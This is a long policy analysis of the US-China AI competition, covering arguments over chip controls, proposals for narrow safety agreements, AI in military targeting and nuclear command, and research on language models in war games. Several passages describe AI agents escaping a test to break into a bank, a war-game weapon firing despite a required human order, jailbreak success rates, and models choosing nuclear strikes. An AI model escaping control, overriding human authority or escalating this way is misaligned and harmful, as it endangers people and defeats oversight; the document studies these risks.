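Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a longer history of the argument. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose an AI safety testing bill on the grounds that it would let China take the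 lead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence deal, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Transformer accepts that some of these people sincerely fear China, but disputes whether Beijing is racing towards AGI at all.

Karp himself acknowledges that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and writes that its interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned". As evidence, he says that Palantir was never in Russia. That suggests the company was willing to forgo some business for political reasons, but it does not show that the Pentagon needs more of Palantir's software. A company whose main customers are American and allied governments would say its interests aligned with the country's in any case.

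Amodei has answered doubts about Anthropic's motives by noting that it is a public benefit corporation, which must legally consider a public purpose as well as profit. His better evidence is the proposal to let the government block unsafe models, which could cost Anthropic a lot of money. But Sacks says AI companies want to slow down because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and because customers prefer reliable models anyway. He also accuses them of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. Chip controls do help Anthropic by holding back Chinese companies that undercut its prices.

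Altman did not answer the objection in his essay. The newspaper identified him as OpenAI's chief executive, and he asked for government help to build data centres and power plants that his company would need. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, also saw a suggestion in the essay that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Opponents of the controls have interests too. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, and Wright's coalition represents businesses that build AI. Sacks has invested in several technology companies, including Palantir and xAI. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, but those links make its criticism of Amodei more credible. Some companies would profit from selling chips to China and others from withholding them, so a reader can't settle the question by asking who gains.

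Outsiders can compare estimates of Chinese chip production or find out whether China bought the H200. Amodei's forecast for 2027 and Brose's belief in an unrecoverable lead are much harder to test, so readers have to take them on trust, and both come from people whose companies benefit if readers accept them. Thiessen names Brose's employer but relies on Brose for his central point, much as Friedman relies on Mundie.

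The editorials are somewhat useful as evidence because newspapers do not sell chips or models, and three boards with different politics all opposed the H200 sales. But Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, founded Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

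## The argument for narrow deals between rivals

Gina Raimondo, who oversaw the chip controls of 2022 as Joe Biden's commerce secretary, still wants America to lead in AI. But in a guest essay in TIME, *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, Raimondo (2026) asks Washington to work with Beijing on the technology's risks while trying to beat it on the technology itself. Twelve days later, she told a Bloomberg forum in New Delhi that no country, company or industry could manage AI alone, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作*, 2026). She called for common standards and said she did not want to slow AI down.

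Supporters of narrow deals think the United States and China can make them before they trust each other or one of them wins, because it is in each government's own interest to avoid certain accidents and attacks.

### Self-interest in place of trust

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who covers Asian technology, sets a modest aim in her September column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). She wants each side to see what the other fears from AI and how it is responding. Otherwise, she argues, each will suspect the other of ignoring safety and use that suspicion to justify its own recklessness. She also wants the talks kept apart from trade bargaining, so that nobody offers tariff cuts or chips in return for promises about safety.

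Learning more about a rival's AI development is reassuring only if the rival is being careful. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. An American official might take that as a reason to help Chinese companies test their models, or as proof that China is reckless.

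Thorbecke draws on Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country tests its models and builds safeguards to protect its own people, whatever the other does. Talks help both do this better. They also help each judge the other, because officials usually can't discuss a danger in detail unless they have thought hard about it. Sheehan also wrote a guest essay for TIME with Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, published six days before the Washington summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accept that neither country is ready to slow down but think the two countries have plenty to talk about.

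Thomas Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, would include other countries. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, a guest essay in the South China Morning Post, Greminger (2026) supports a light "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk". Governments would agree on which risks count as extreme, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. He points out that rival states cooperated to protect the ozone layer. But the ozone treaty named particular chemicals and set dates for phasing them out, and his compact is not yet that specific.

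### What governments would have to reveal

Four of the five measures that these and other writers propose could begin soon. The fifth, an agreement on when to slow down, would require much more disclosure.

| Measure | What a government reveals | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That an AI system in its country has caused a serious accident, and roughly how | Warnings in return, and less risk that the other side mistakes an accident for an attack |
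| Shared testing methods | How its experts set up tests for dangerous abilities | Safer foreign models, which its own citizens may use or suffer from |
| Keeping dangerous tools from small attackers | Threats it has seen, software flaws it has found and how its companies screen users | Fewer attacks by groups that do not fear retaliation |
| Human control of weapons | Its stated policy | Some reassurance that a machine will not start a war |
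| Agreed points for slowing down | What its leading companies are building, and how fast | Confidence that its own restraint will not give its rival the lead |

### Incident warnings

Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American servers and conclude that Washington had ordered it. Washington could correct that mistake with a quick call and tell the bank what to look for. But it would have to admit that an American company had lost control of its product, and the details might show Beijing what the product could do.

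In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren want regular meetings as well as a telephone line. Officials would first agree on what counts as an incident, then exchange information routinely, settle how to notify each other and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The choice is slightly awkward because China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

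China has also left a crisis line unanswered. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former American diplomat, recalls that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart during the spy balloon incident of 2023 and that China's military did not connect the call. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, acknowledges this mixed history but still proposes an "AI red phone" in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A line that sometimes works is worth having because it costs so little, as long as neither government neglects its own defences in the expectation of a warning. Trump and Xi agreed to create one in September, as Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

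### Shared testing methods

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a guest essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Knight and Singer (2026) want the two countries to share their methods of looking for dangers but not their findings. Experts could discuss how to organize a red team, a group that attacks a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, without disclosing which attacks worked.

In biology, for example, to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous compound, researchers might ask people with different levels of training to make a harmless substitute. Some would use the model and others only published papers, and the researchers would compare their speed and accuracy. Knight and Singer would have rivals share the laboratory's safety rules and suitable substitutes, but not the methods experts use to get help from the model.

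The United States would benefit because Americans are exposed to Chinese models too. Knight and Singer cite American government tests in which standard tricks for getting past safeguards worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. China has experience to offer in return. Sheehan says it has spent four years building a system for registering and testing AI models without dramatically slowing innovation.

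Sheehan concedes that learning to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. Those numbers are illustrative, and no existing scale could measure them. A company that learns a good test of a model's ability to find software flaws can also use it as a training target for its next model, so officials would often have to guess whether sharing a technique would add more to safety than to capability.

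The Center for American Progress proposes avoiding some of this bargaining by publishing research on how to keep AI under control, possibly even if China publishes none. Chinese companies could then build the methods into models that people download worldwide.

### Keeping dangerous tools from small attackers

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the purpose of the talks was to discuss how the two countries could keep powerful models from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. Kimmel's survey suggests that this was a sensible choice of topic. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from the AI safety field and unofficial dialogues, to score twelve topics for feasibility and value. The topics that scored best overall included weapons of mass destruction, controls on what models reveal about biology, and nonstate attackers.

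The former officials were less hopeful than the other group on nearly every topic. They thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software. The sample was small, with thirteen people drawn mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the more pessimistic group had experience negotiating with the Chinese government.

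Open-weight models make a deal to keep dangerous tools from small attackers much harder to carry out than to agree on. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would let experts work together on making these models more secure. They would not press China to restrict the models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. This may be necessary to keep China in the talks, but it leaves small attackers with their easiest source of dangerous tools.

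MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Anthropic shares Mythos with about 150 organizations, none of them Chinese, so Chinese hospitals and banks cannot use one of the best defensive tools against the gangs both governments say they fear.

### Human control of weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, a commitment that didn't require either government to reveal anything about how its nuclear forces worked. The statement still took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), a guest essay by Biden's national security adviser. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing to it would set China apart from Russia.

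MacCarthy and Schonander see the statement as a model for other understandings. They say each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, so diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. For the same reason, the statement needed no inspectors, but it probably changed little in practice. Extending the principle to conventional weapons would be more useful but harder, because armies already want AI in those systems and neither side could check the other's software without seeing how it works in combat.

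### Agreeing in advance when to slow down

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, starts from the same distrust but asks for much more. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, a guest essay in Fortune, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models trying harder to manipulate their tests. If those signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of development.

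Inspectors could look for some of Wagman's signs from outside, such as a sudden rise in computing power, but others would appear only in company records that neither government wants its rival to read. Wagman accepts that checks will never be perfect, and wants the chance of being caught and the consequences to be great enough that both governments choose to comply.

She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, whose members assess one another's controls on dirty money and publish lists of countries that fall short. Banks then treat those countries with caution, which gives their governments a reason to improve those controls. The task force shows that governments can cooperate without much trust. But its lists work best on countries that depend on foreign banks, and nobody has comparable power over both the United States and China.

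### Keeping chips out of the talks

When American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who wanted to talk about export controls. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), concludes that Washington should reject any deal that swaps chips for safety. Sheehan agrees, because he thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly.

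In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib expects Beijing to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

Singer and Salib can both be right, because they have different agreements in mind. China gains from a warning about a runaway AI system even if it never gets another Nvidia chip, so the two countries can share such warnings even during a trade dispute. An agreement to slow AI development would affect which country leads, and so does access to chips, so Wagman's proposal would be very hard to negotiate without discussing chips.

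### How this differs from Friedman's proposals

In September 2025 Friedman called for a shared moral referee inside every AI system. Supporters of narrow deals avoid the problem of conflicting laws that his proposal raised. Wagman does not expect the two governments to agree soon on privacy, censorship or the values AI should serve, so her plan would not require them to decide, for example, whether an assistant may email a political leaflet to Shanghai.

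Friedman's narrower request of May 2026 is much closer to theirs, but it still depends on the two governments and seven companies acting together. Sheehan expects Washington and Beijing to make the most important decisions separately, with talks to support them. If the talks collapsed, each country could continue with most of Sheehan's plan, but Friedman's would fail.

### Too little to matter

Robert Wright, who shares Friedman's hopes for cooperation, thinks "surgical collaboration won't be enough". In NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he argues that safety will require close policy coordination, supported by deep economic, cultural and scientific ties that would help each country learn what the other was doing. Such ties have not reliably protected the two countries in the past. They were more closely connected in 2015, when Xi and President Barack Obama agreed not to support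 hacking to steal trade secrets, but Kimmel describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable.

Wright also quotes an unexpected ally, Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk. Harris wants the American government to take its time vetting dangerous models, but fears that China would use the delay to catch up. He concludes that the United States will eventually need either an enforceable treaty or a campaign of sabotage short of war.

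Wright and Harris have a strong case about loss of control. None of the four modest measures would make a company delay a model it could not control, and Sheehan admits that his approach may be insufficient. But a warning or a better test can help against accidents and small attackers without a treaty. Even these measures need competent staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

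### What Beijing might gain

Other critics fear that talks would help China catch up. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to close the gap. He would still hold narrow talks while keeping maximum pressure on China's AI industry. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Kimmel describes a third worry, that Beijing would drag out negotiations to preserve the status quo.

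Drawing out the talks would gain China time only if America waited for them to finish. Sheehan and Thorbecke do not ask America to pause development or suspend export controls during the talks, so delay would gain China little. Harris's proposal is more vulnerable to delay because he wants America to hold models back.

The fear that talks would give China useful knowledge is more serious, especially where a test could also guide training. But information would flow both ways. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials told the South China Morning Post that talks would show Washington something of China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have the opposite suspicion to McGuire's, that America wants to use safety talks to contain China.

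R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that one side could break an agreement undetected and get ahead while the other remained constrained. This is a strong objection to Wagman's brakes, but it hardly applies to a telephone line or a seminar on testing, because neither constrains anyone. The institute recommends talking to China without signing anything. Sheehan, who treats binding agreements as a bonus, would begin in much the same way.

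## National-security columnists on AI in war

Columnists who cover the military write mostly about armies, which are giving software more tasks while diplomats discuss human control of weapons. They want American forces to stay ahead of China's, and several also fear that fast machines could start a war that nobody intended.

### Four columnists

David Ignatius of The Washington Post came to the subject early. In two December 2022 columns, a month after reporting Kissinger's warning, he described how software helped Ukraine's army find Russian targets. The headline of the second column said that "dangers lurk". After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, he argued that China was weaker, and America stronger, than they had looked at the meeting. *The Washington Post's David Ignatius Underestimates Xi Jinping* (2026), a hostile reply, calls him an apologist for the armed forces and the intelligence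 agencies.

Max Boot, long a columnist at the same newspaper, drew a more worried conclusion from the 2026 war with Iran. In *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he says the Pentagon's most obvious strength is bombing precisely with little risk to its own people. But he thinks the war exposed weaknesses that the Pentagon must fix before it fights a more dangerous enemy.

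James Stavridis, a retired admiral who writes for Bloomberg, wrote the 2021 novel *2034* with Elliot Ackerman about a war between the United States and China. In the novel, a Chinese cyberattack blinds American warships, and the fighting ends with nuclear strikes on cities in both countries. Hal Brands, another Bloomberg columnist, fears that America could lose its lead in AI, and he makes the most explicit case that American superiority keeps the peace.

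### From detection to strike

Soldiers call the steps between finding a target and hitting it the "kill chain".

1. Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect images and signals.
2. Analysts or software search them for anything that looks like a target, such as a missile launcher, and compare it with other evidence.
3. Planners or software rank the possible targets and match each with a weapon.
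4. Officers check that the target is what it appears to be, and lawyers check that the strike would be legal.
5. A commander gives the order and a crew fires.
6. New images show whether the strike worked.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), a reported article for Vox, Joshua Keating traces the Pentagon's early AI projects partly to officers' frustration in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the army collected huge amounts of data but often found threats too late to save its troops. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, has since passed dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukrainian forces.

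Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), a guest essay, says that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. A 2026 guest essay in Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American military, describes how Anthropic's Claude picked out and prioritized important targets in the same war. The essay praises Claude's speed and concludes that Washington should tighten controls on exports of such technology.

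The fourth step, checking targets, does not get faster just because the earlier ones do. Suppose ten officers each spend 12 hours a day on this. If software proposes 100 targets a day, they have 72 minutes for each. If it proposes 1,000, they have about seven, unless the army finds more reviewers.

The reviewers also have mistakes to catch. A US Air Force doctrine note predicts that AI will find "needles in a haystack" but warns that bad data can lead it to wrong decisions, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. Some reports gave Lavender, a system that Israel used to identify Hamas targets in Gaza, an error rate of about 10 percent. At that rate, a list of 13,000 targets would contain about 1,300 wrong ones. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the American systems in Iran, so this estimate is only a rough indication of how much work reviewers might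 face.

One American strike in Iran hit a school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Keating wrote in June that it was unclear whether AI played any part. Semafor attributed the mistake to human reviewers, who missed both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. If so, the error got past the human check that armies rely on to make AI targeting safe.

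### Drones in a war over Taiwan

To invade Taiwan, China would have to send ships across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. American planners hope to meet them with large numbers of small, cheap drones, a plan they call a "hellscape". Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, presented the general approach in August 2023 as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Quincy Institute's *Beware of Pentagon Techno-Enthusiasm* (2023) quotes her promise of "attritable, autonomous systems in all domains", where "attritable" means cheap enough to lose.

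A drone swarm works by exhausting the defender. If a warship carries 100 interceptor missiles and every one hits, 50 of 150 drones still get through. The ship may also spend a million-dollar missile on a drone that costs a few thousand dollars.

AI matters because people could not steer large numbers of drones one by one, and because China would jam the radio links. A drone that loses contact with its operator must either abort its mission or find a target by itself. Human control is therefore hardest to keep when autonomous drones are most useful.

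David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan doubt that buying drones will be enough. They argue in a *Foreign Affairs* guest essay that the Pentagon has not worked out how to organize and command autonomous forces. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, they expect "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare" unless it does.

Paul Scharre (2026), a former Pentagon official now at the think tank CNAS, writes that the United States once had big leads in stealth and precision weapons but won't have one in drones or military AI. Both are spreading to small states and armed groups, which can now do more damage than their size would suggest. A better frontier model may therefore give the United States only a modest advantage in battle. The same spread could help Taiwan, which would be the smaller side in a Chinese invasion.

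### Less time to think

Faster analysis could in principle make war less likely by giving commanders more time to decide. Suppose an army needs 50 minutes to understand what it has sighted and ten to decide whether to strike. If AI cuts the analysis to five minutes, the commander can either spend 55 minutes deciding or strike after 15. Armies have mostly used AI in wars against much weaker opponents, when they could safely wait. A commander who faces an equally fast enemy may lose ships by waiting, and so has a strong reason to shoot sooner.

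Scharre compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the American stock market lost nearly 9 percent of its value within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. He fears a "flash war", in which two armies' systems react to each other's moves before anyone understands the first one. No outside authority can suspend a battle the way stock exchanges can suspend trading while people find out what went wrong. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez, Scharre asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed, and said nobody had a good answer.

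Keating reports an example from Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear weapons at the Middlebury Institute. In it, the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a long-range, non-nuclear missile, but the launch fails. An AI system then reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but China's leaders would have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear. The system could work as its designers intended and still bring the two countries closer to nuclear war.

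James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment worries that if AI helped America win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would come under pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has evidence that suggests otherwise. In a chapter that Alnajar quotes in a book review, she concludes that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". If she is right, a deadly accident may be more dangerous than a slow loss of power, because the accident gives a country a reason to be angry.

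### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

Schneider's institute has built a war game around such an accident. Keating played it in the autumn of 2025 as one of the generals advising Xi. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used an American version in *Human vs. Machine*, in which the players advise the US president. In both versions, the United States and China confront each other near Taiwan in 2026, and one side has a new AI weapon.

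| Moment | Chinese team's version | American team's version | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleets meet | American ships and aircraft crowd the area, and their intentions are unclear | Many small Chinese militia boats surround an aircraft carrier's group | Either government can pull its ships back |
| Commanders want the AI | It would tell friend from foe across the fleet, choose the best response and fire at threats | It could pick targets for a crew or fire by itself | Leaders can leave it off or require a final human order |
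| The AI fails | It fires on an American ship and kills soldiers | It misfires and kills Chinese militia members | A person could stop the shot only if the fault leaves the final order in human hands |
| The other side responds | American ships patrol with Taiwan's navy, and an alliance seems close | China either escalates or tries to keep things as they are | Leaders can explain the accident and wait before answering |

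The Chinese team heard that its system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. If that means it correctly identifies 95 of every 100 ships and aircraft, it would misidentify two out of 40 on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake among those 40 would be about 87 percent, and even one could be dangerous in a crowded strait.

Keating's team required a human order before each shot, and the system fired anyway. In the American version, the president uses the weapon whatever the players recommend. The game shows what people do after an accident, when one government knows that its machine failed and the other has seen only an attack. It can't show how likely an accident is or how often human control would prevent one, because the organizers scripted the accident.

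All the groups in Keating's session kept a human in charge of firing, however bad the crisis became. Lamparth and colleagues tested the American version on 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. They told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. This made no measurable difference to the teams' choices, though China's behaviour did. Good information about a weapon's reliability may therefore matter less in a crisis than engineers hope.

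### AI in nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine anyway. According to the article, AI is likely to raise the risk of nuclear war in other ways, by feeding arms races, causing miscalculations and speeding up events.

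These dangers arise before anyone decides to launch. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* reports that AI is starting to enter command and early-warning systems, and considers whether better data would reduce nuclear risk or just speed up escalation. A president might personally give every order and still rely on a false warning.

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a human making a good decision. In 1983, the Soviet officer's screen showed a warning that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and he did not pass the warning on as genuine. It was a false alarm. A program could apply the same rule, but only if it had learned the rule beforehand and gave it enough weight against the sensor data.

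A chatbot can influence a crisis without being in charge of missiles. Keating notes that the top American general in South Korea said he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions.

### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published by Rivera and colleagues in January 2024, tested what such advice might look like in games with eight invented countries. In each game, one language model played all eight for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, in which people score a model's answers.

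This experiment stayed in the news long after its models were out of date. In the Politico article *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) described Schneider's alarm at how "the latest generation" of AI behaved in war games, but listed the same five models, which were about two years old by then. Futurism quoted Schneider as saying, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

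In one of the few direct comparisons between models and people, Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same Taiwan game as the 214 experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled people less. These two models were also more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets. When the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not change significantly, and the discussions they generated between team members had oddly little disagreement.

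In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they prompted it to write about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security are premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the less aggressive countries achieved their aims, so a model that just conceded would also have scored well.

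In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. None chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

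Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its share of wins rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne built the deadlines into particular crises, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a model will offer calm advice when time is short.

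In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave 151 situations to eight American and Chinese models, varied the country the models advised and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

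The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each crisis question five times, the model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second try might produce the opposite advice. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had found the same problem in an earlier experiment on a Taiwan crisis.

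A model's country of origin was a poor predictor of how often it chose nuclear threats or attacks. GLM and DeepSeek, both Chinese, chose them most often, but ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose them least. The country a model was advising mattered more. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

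Language can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power that was already beating a defenceless enemy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English trials and none of the Japanese ones. With the question kept in English, Claude launched in 93 percent of trials when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language.

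GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments. Its results depended heavily on the rules, so a model's rate of nuclear use means little without a description of the game. GPT-5.2 almost always launched in Touchent's game, where a launch guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. It used nuclear weapons in about two-thirds of Payne's longer contests but recommended them in under 2 percent of its crisis answers in Jensen's experiment.

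A researcher at RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes a similar objection in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He argues that abstract contests between models reveal little about real escalation, so he gives military doctrine and past cases to a model and studies a detailed scenario of a Taiwan war in 2030. This is more realistic, but it still doesn't show what people would do. As War on the Rocks points out, war games are valuable largely because they record how experienced people judge a situation. The published experiments are better evidence that armies should test a model before taking its advice than that AI is naturally warlike.

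### Faster adoption and accidental war

Brands defends American superiority as a source of safety. In an 18-chapter book he edited on AI and world politics, he writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". The book also includes Schneider's chapter on how wars escalate and one by Mark Leonard, who expects AI to become an ordinary commodity that gives nobody a lasting lead. Alnajar points out that Brands himself writes in his conclusion that first movers are "eventually overtaken". If that applies to America too, Brands needs another source of stability for when its lead ends.

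Brands has little faith in summits. In *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future*, he dismisses the previous day's "ridiculous summit in Shenzhen" and says that great powers now compete without pause and fight vicious proxy wars, from Ukraine to the Red Sea. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank, had the piece on its site by 20 November 2026. It probably appeared first in Bloomberg, since AEI often republishes his columns from there.

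Two months earlier, another AEI commentary, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, had argued that to slow its own AI development, Washington must secure matching restraint from China. That would take hard negotiation, probably between the two leaders. Brands's view that the Shenzhen meeting achieved nothing is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how China would come to accept such limits.

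Thiessen relies on Chris Brose of Anduril, who says America must be as careful as possible with AI but cannot slow down. Armies can be careful without slowing down when they use software that schedules repairs or moves supplies, because a mistake there is unlikely to start a war. Care usually takes time with weapons, because engineers have to test a system against jamming and false data, and crews have to learn when to distrust it.

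The Pentagon and Anthropic have already fought over how the military may use the company's AI. Anthropic reportedly insisted that the military never use its software for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that a person be involved in life-and-death decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted much wider use of AI, and the Pentagon threatened to bar the entire government from using Anthropic's products.

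Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at the research group GovAI, suggested to Keating that, at a minimum, a system must never exceed the authority people have given it. Armies could adopt AI quickly and still apply that test before deploying a weapon. The Chinese system in the Hoover game would have failed the test because its operators had kept the decision to fire for themselves.

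## How Chinese and Hong Kong writers answered

Chinese scholars read American columns about AI, and some have answered the columnists by name. Many share Friedman's hope for cooperation, but they mostly blame Washington for the lack of it, and some suspect that "AI safety" is a new name for holding China back.

### Xiao Qian's reply to Friedman

After visiting China in March 2025, Friedman asked the United States and China to manage the risks of AGI together, as the United States and the Soviet Union had managed nuclear weapons. He warned that they could do nothing together unless AI systems had "common trust standards" built in. Xiao Qian, deputy head of a security-studies centre at Beijing's Tsinghua University, answered within a month in *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025).

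Xiao accepts most of Friedman's case, agreeing that cooperation is urgent and depends on rebuilding basic trust. She uses English and Chinese dictionary definitions of "trust" to describe a trustworthy partner as credible, predictable and reliable, and she found little of any of these qualities in 2025. Each government suspected the other's intentions, and Trump's foreign policy had made predictability scarce. Even complete trust between Trump and Xi would not make AI reliable or predictable, because models invented facts and nobody could fully explain how they worked.

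Xiao puts most of the blame on Washington. Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy called China a rival, and Biden's 2022 strategy called it the most consequential geopolitical challenge to the United States. American governments also screened investments, restricted technology exports and blacklisted Chinese companies, which China saw as an attempt to stop it from developing. Xiao mentions China's own military and industrial growth only as something that worried Americans. She does not mention Chinese hacking, which The New York Times's editorial board later cited as a reason to stay ahead.

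She proposes that each government define which subjects are too sensitive for cooperation and not keep adding to the list. Officials could then discuss safer subjects, such as principles and good practice, until each side found the other more predictable. She also wants the two countries to promote AI rules at the United Nations and help developing countries use the technology.

A fixed list of sensitive subjects would give diplomats something more specific to negotiate than a vague dispute over national security. Washington would probably resist it, because American officials keep widening the controls as Chinese companies find ways around them. Xiao did not suggest building a safety device into the machines, which Friedman proposed five months later with his trust adjudicator.

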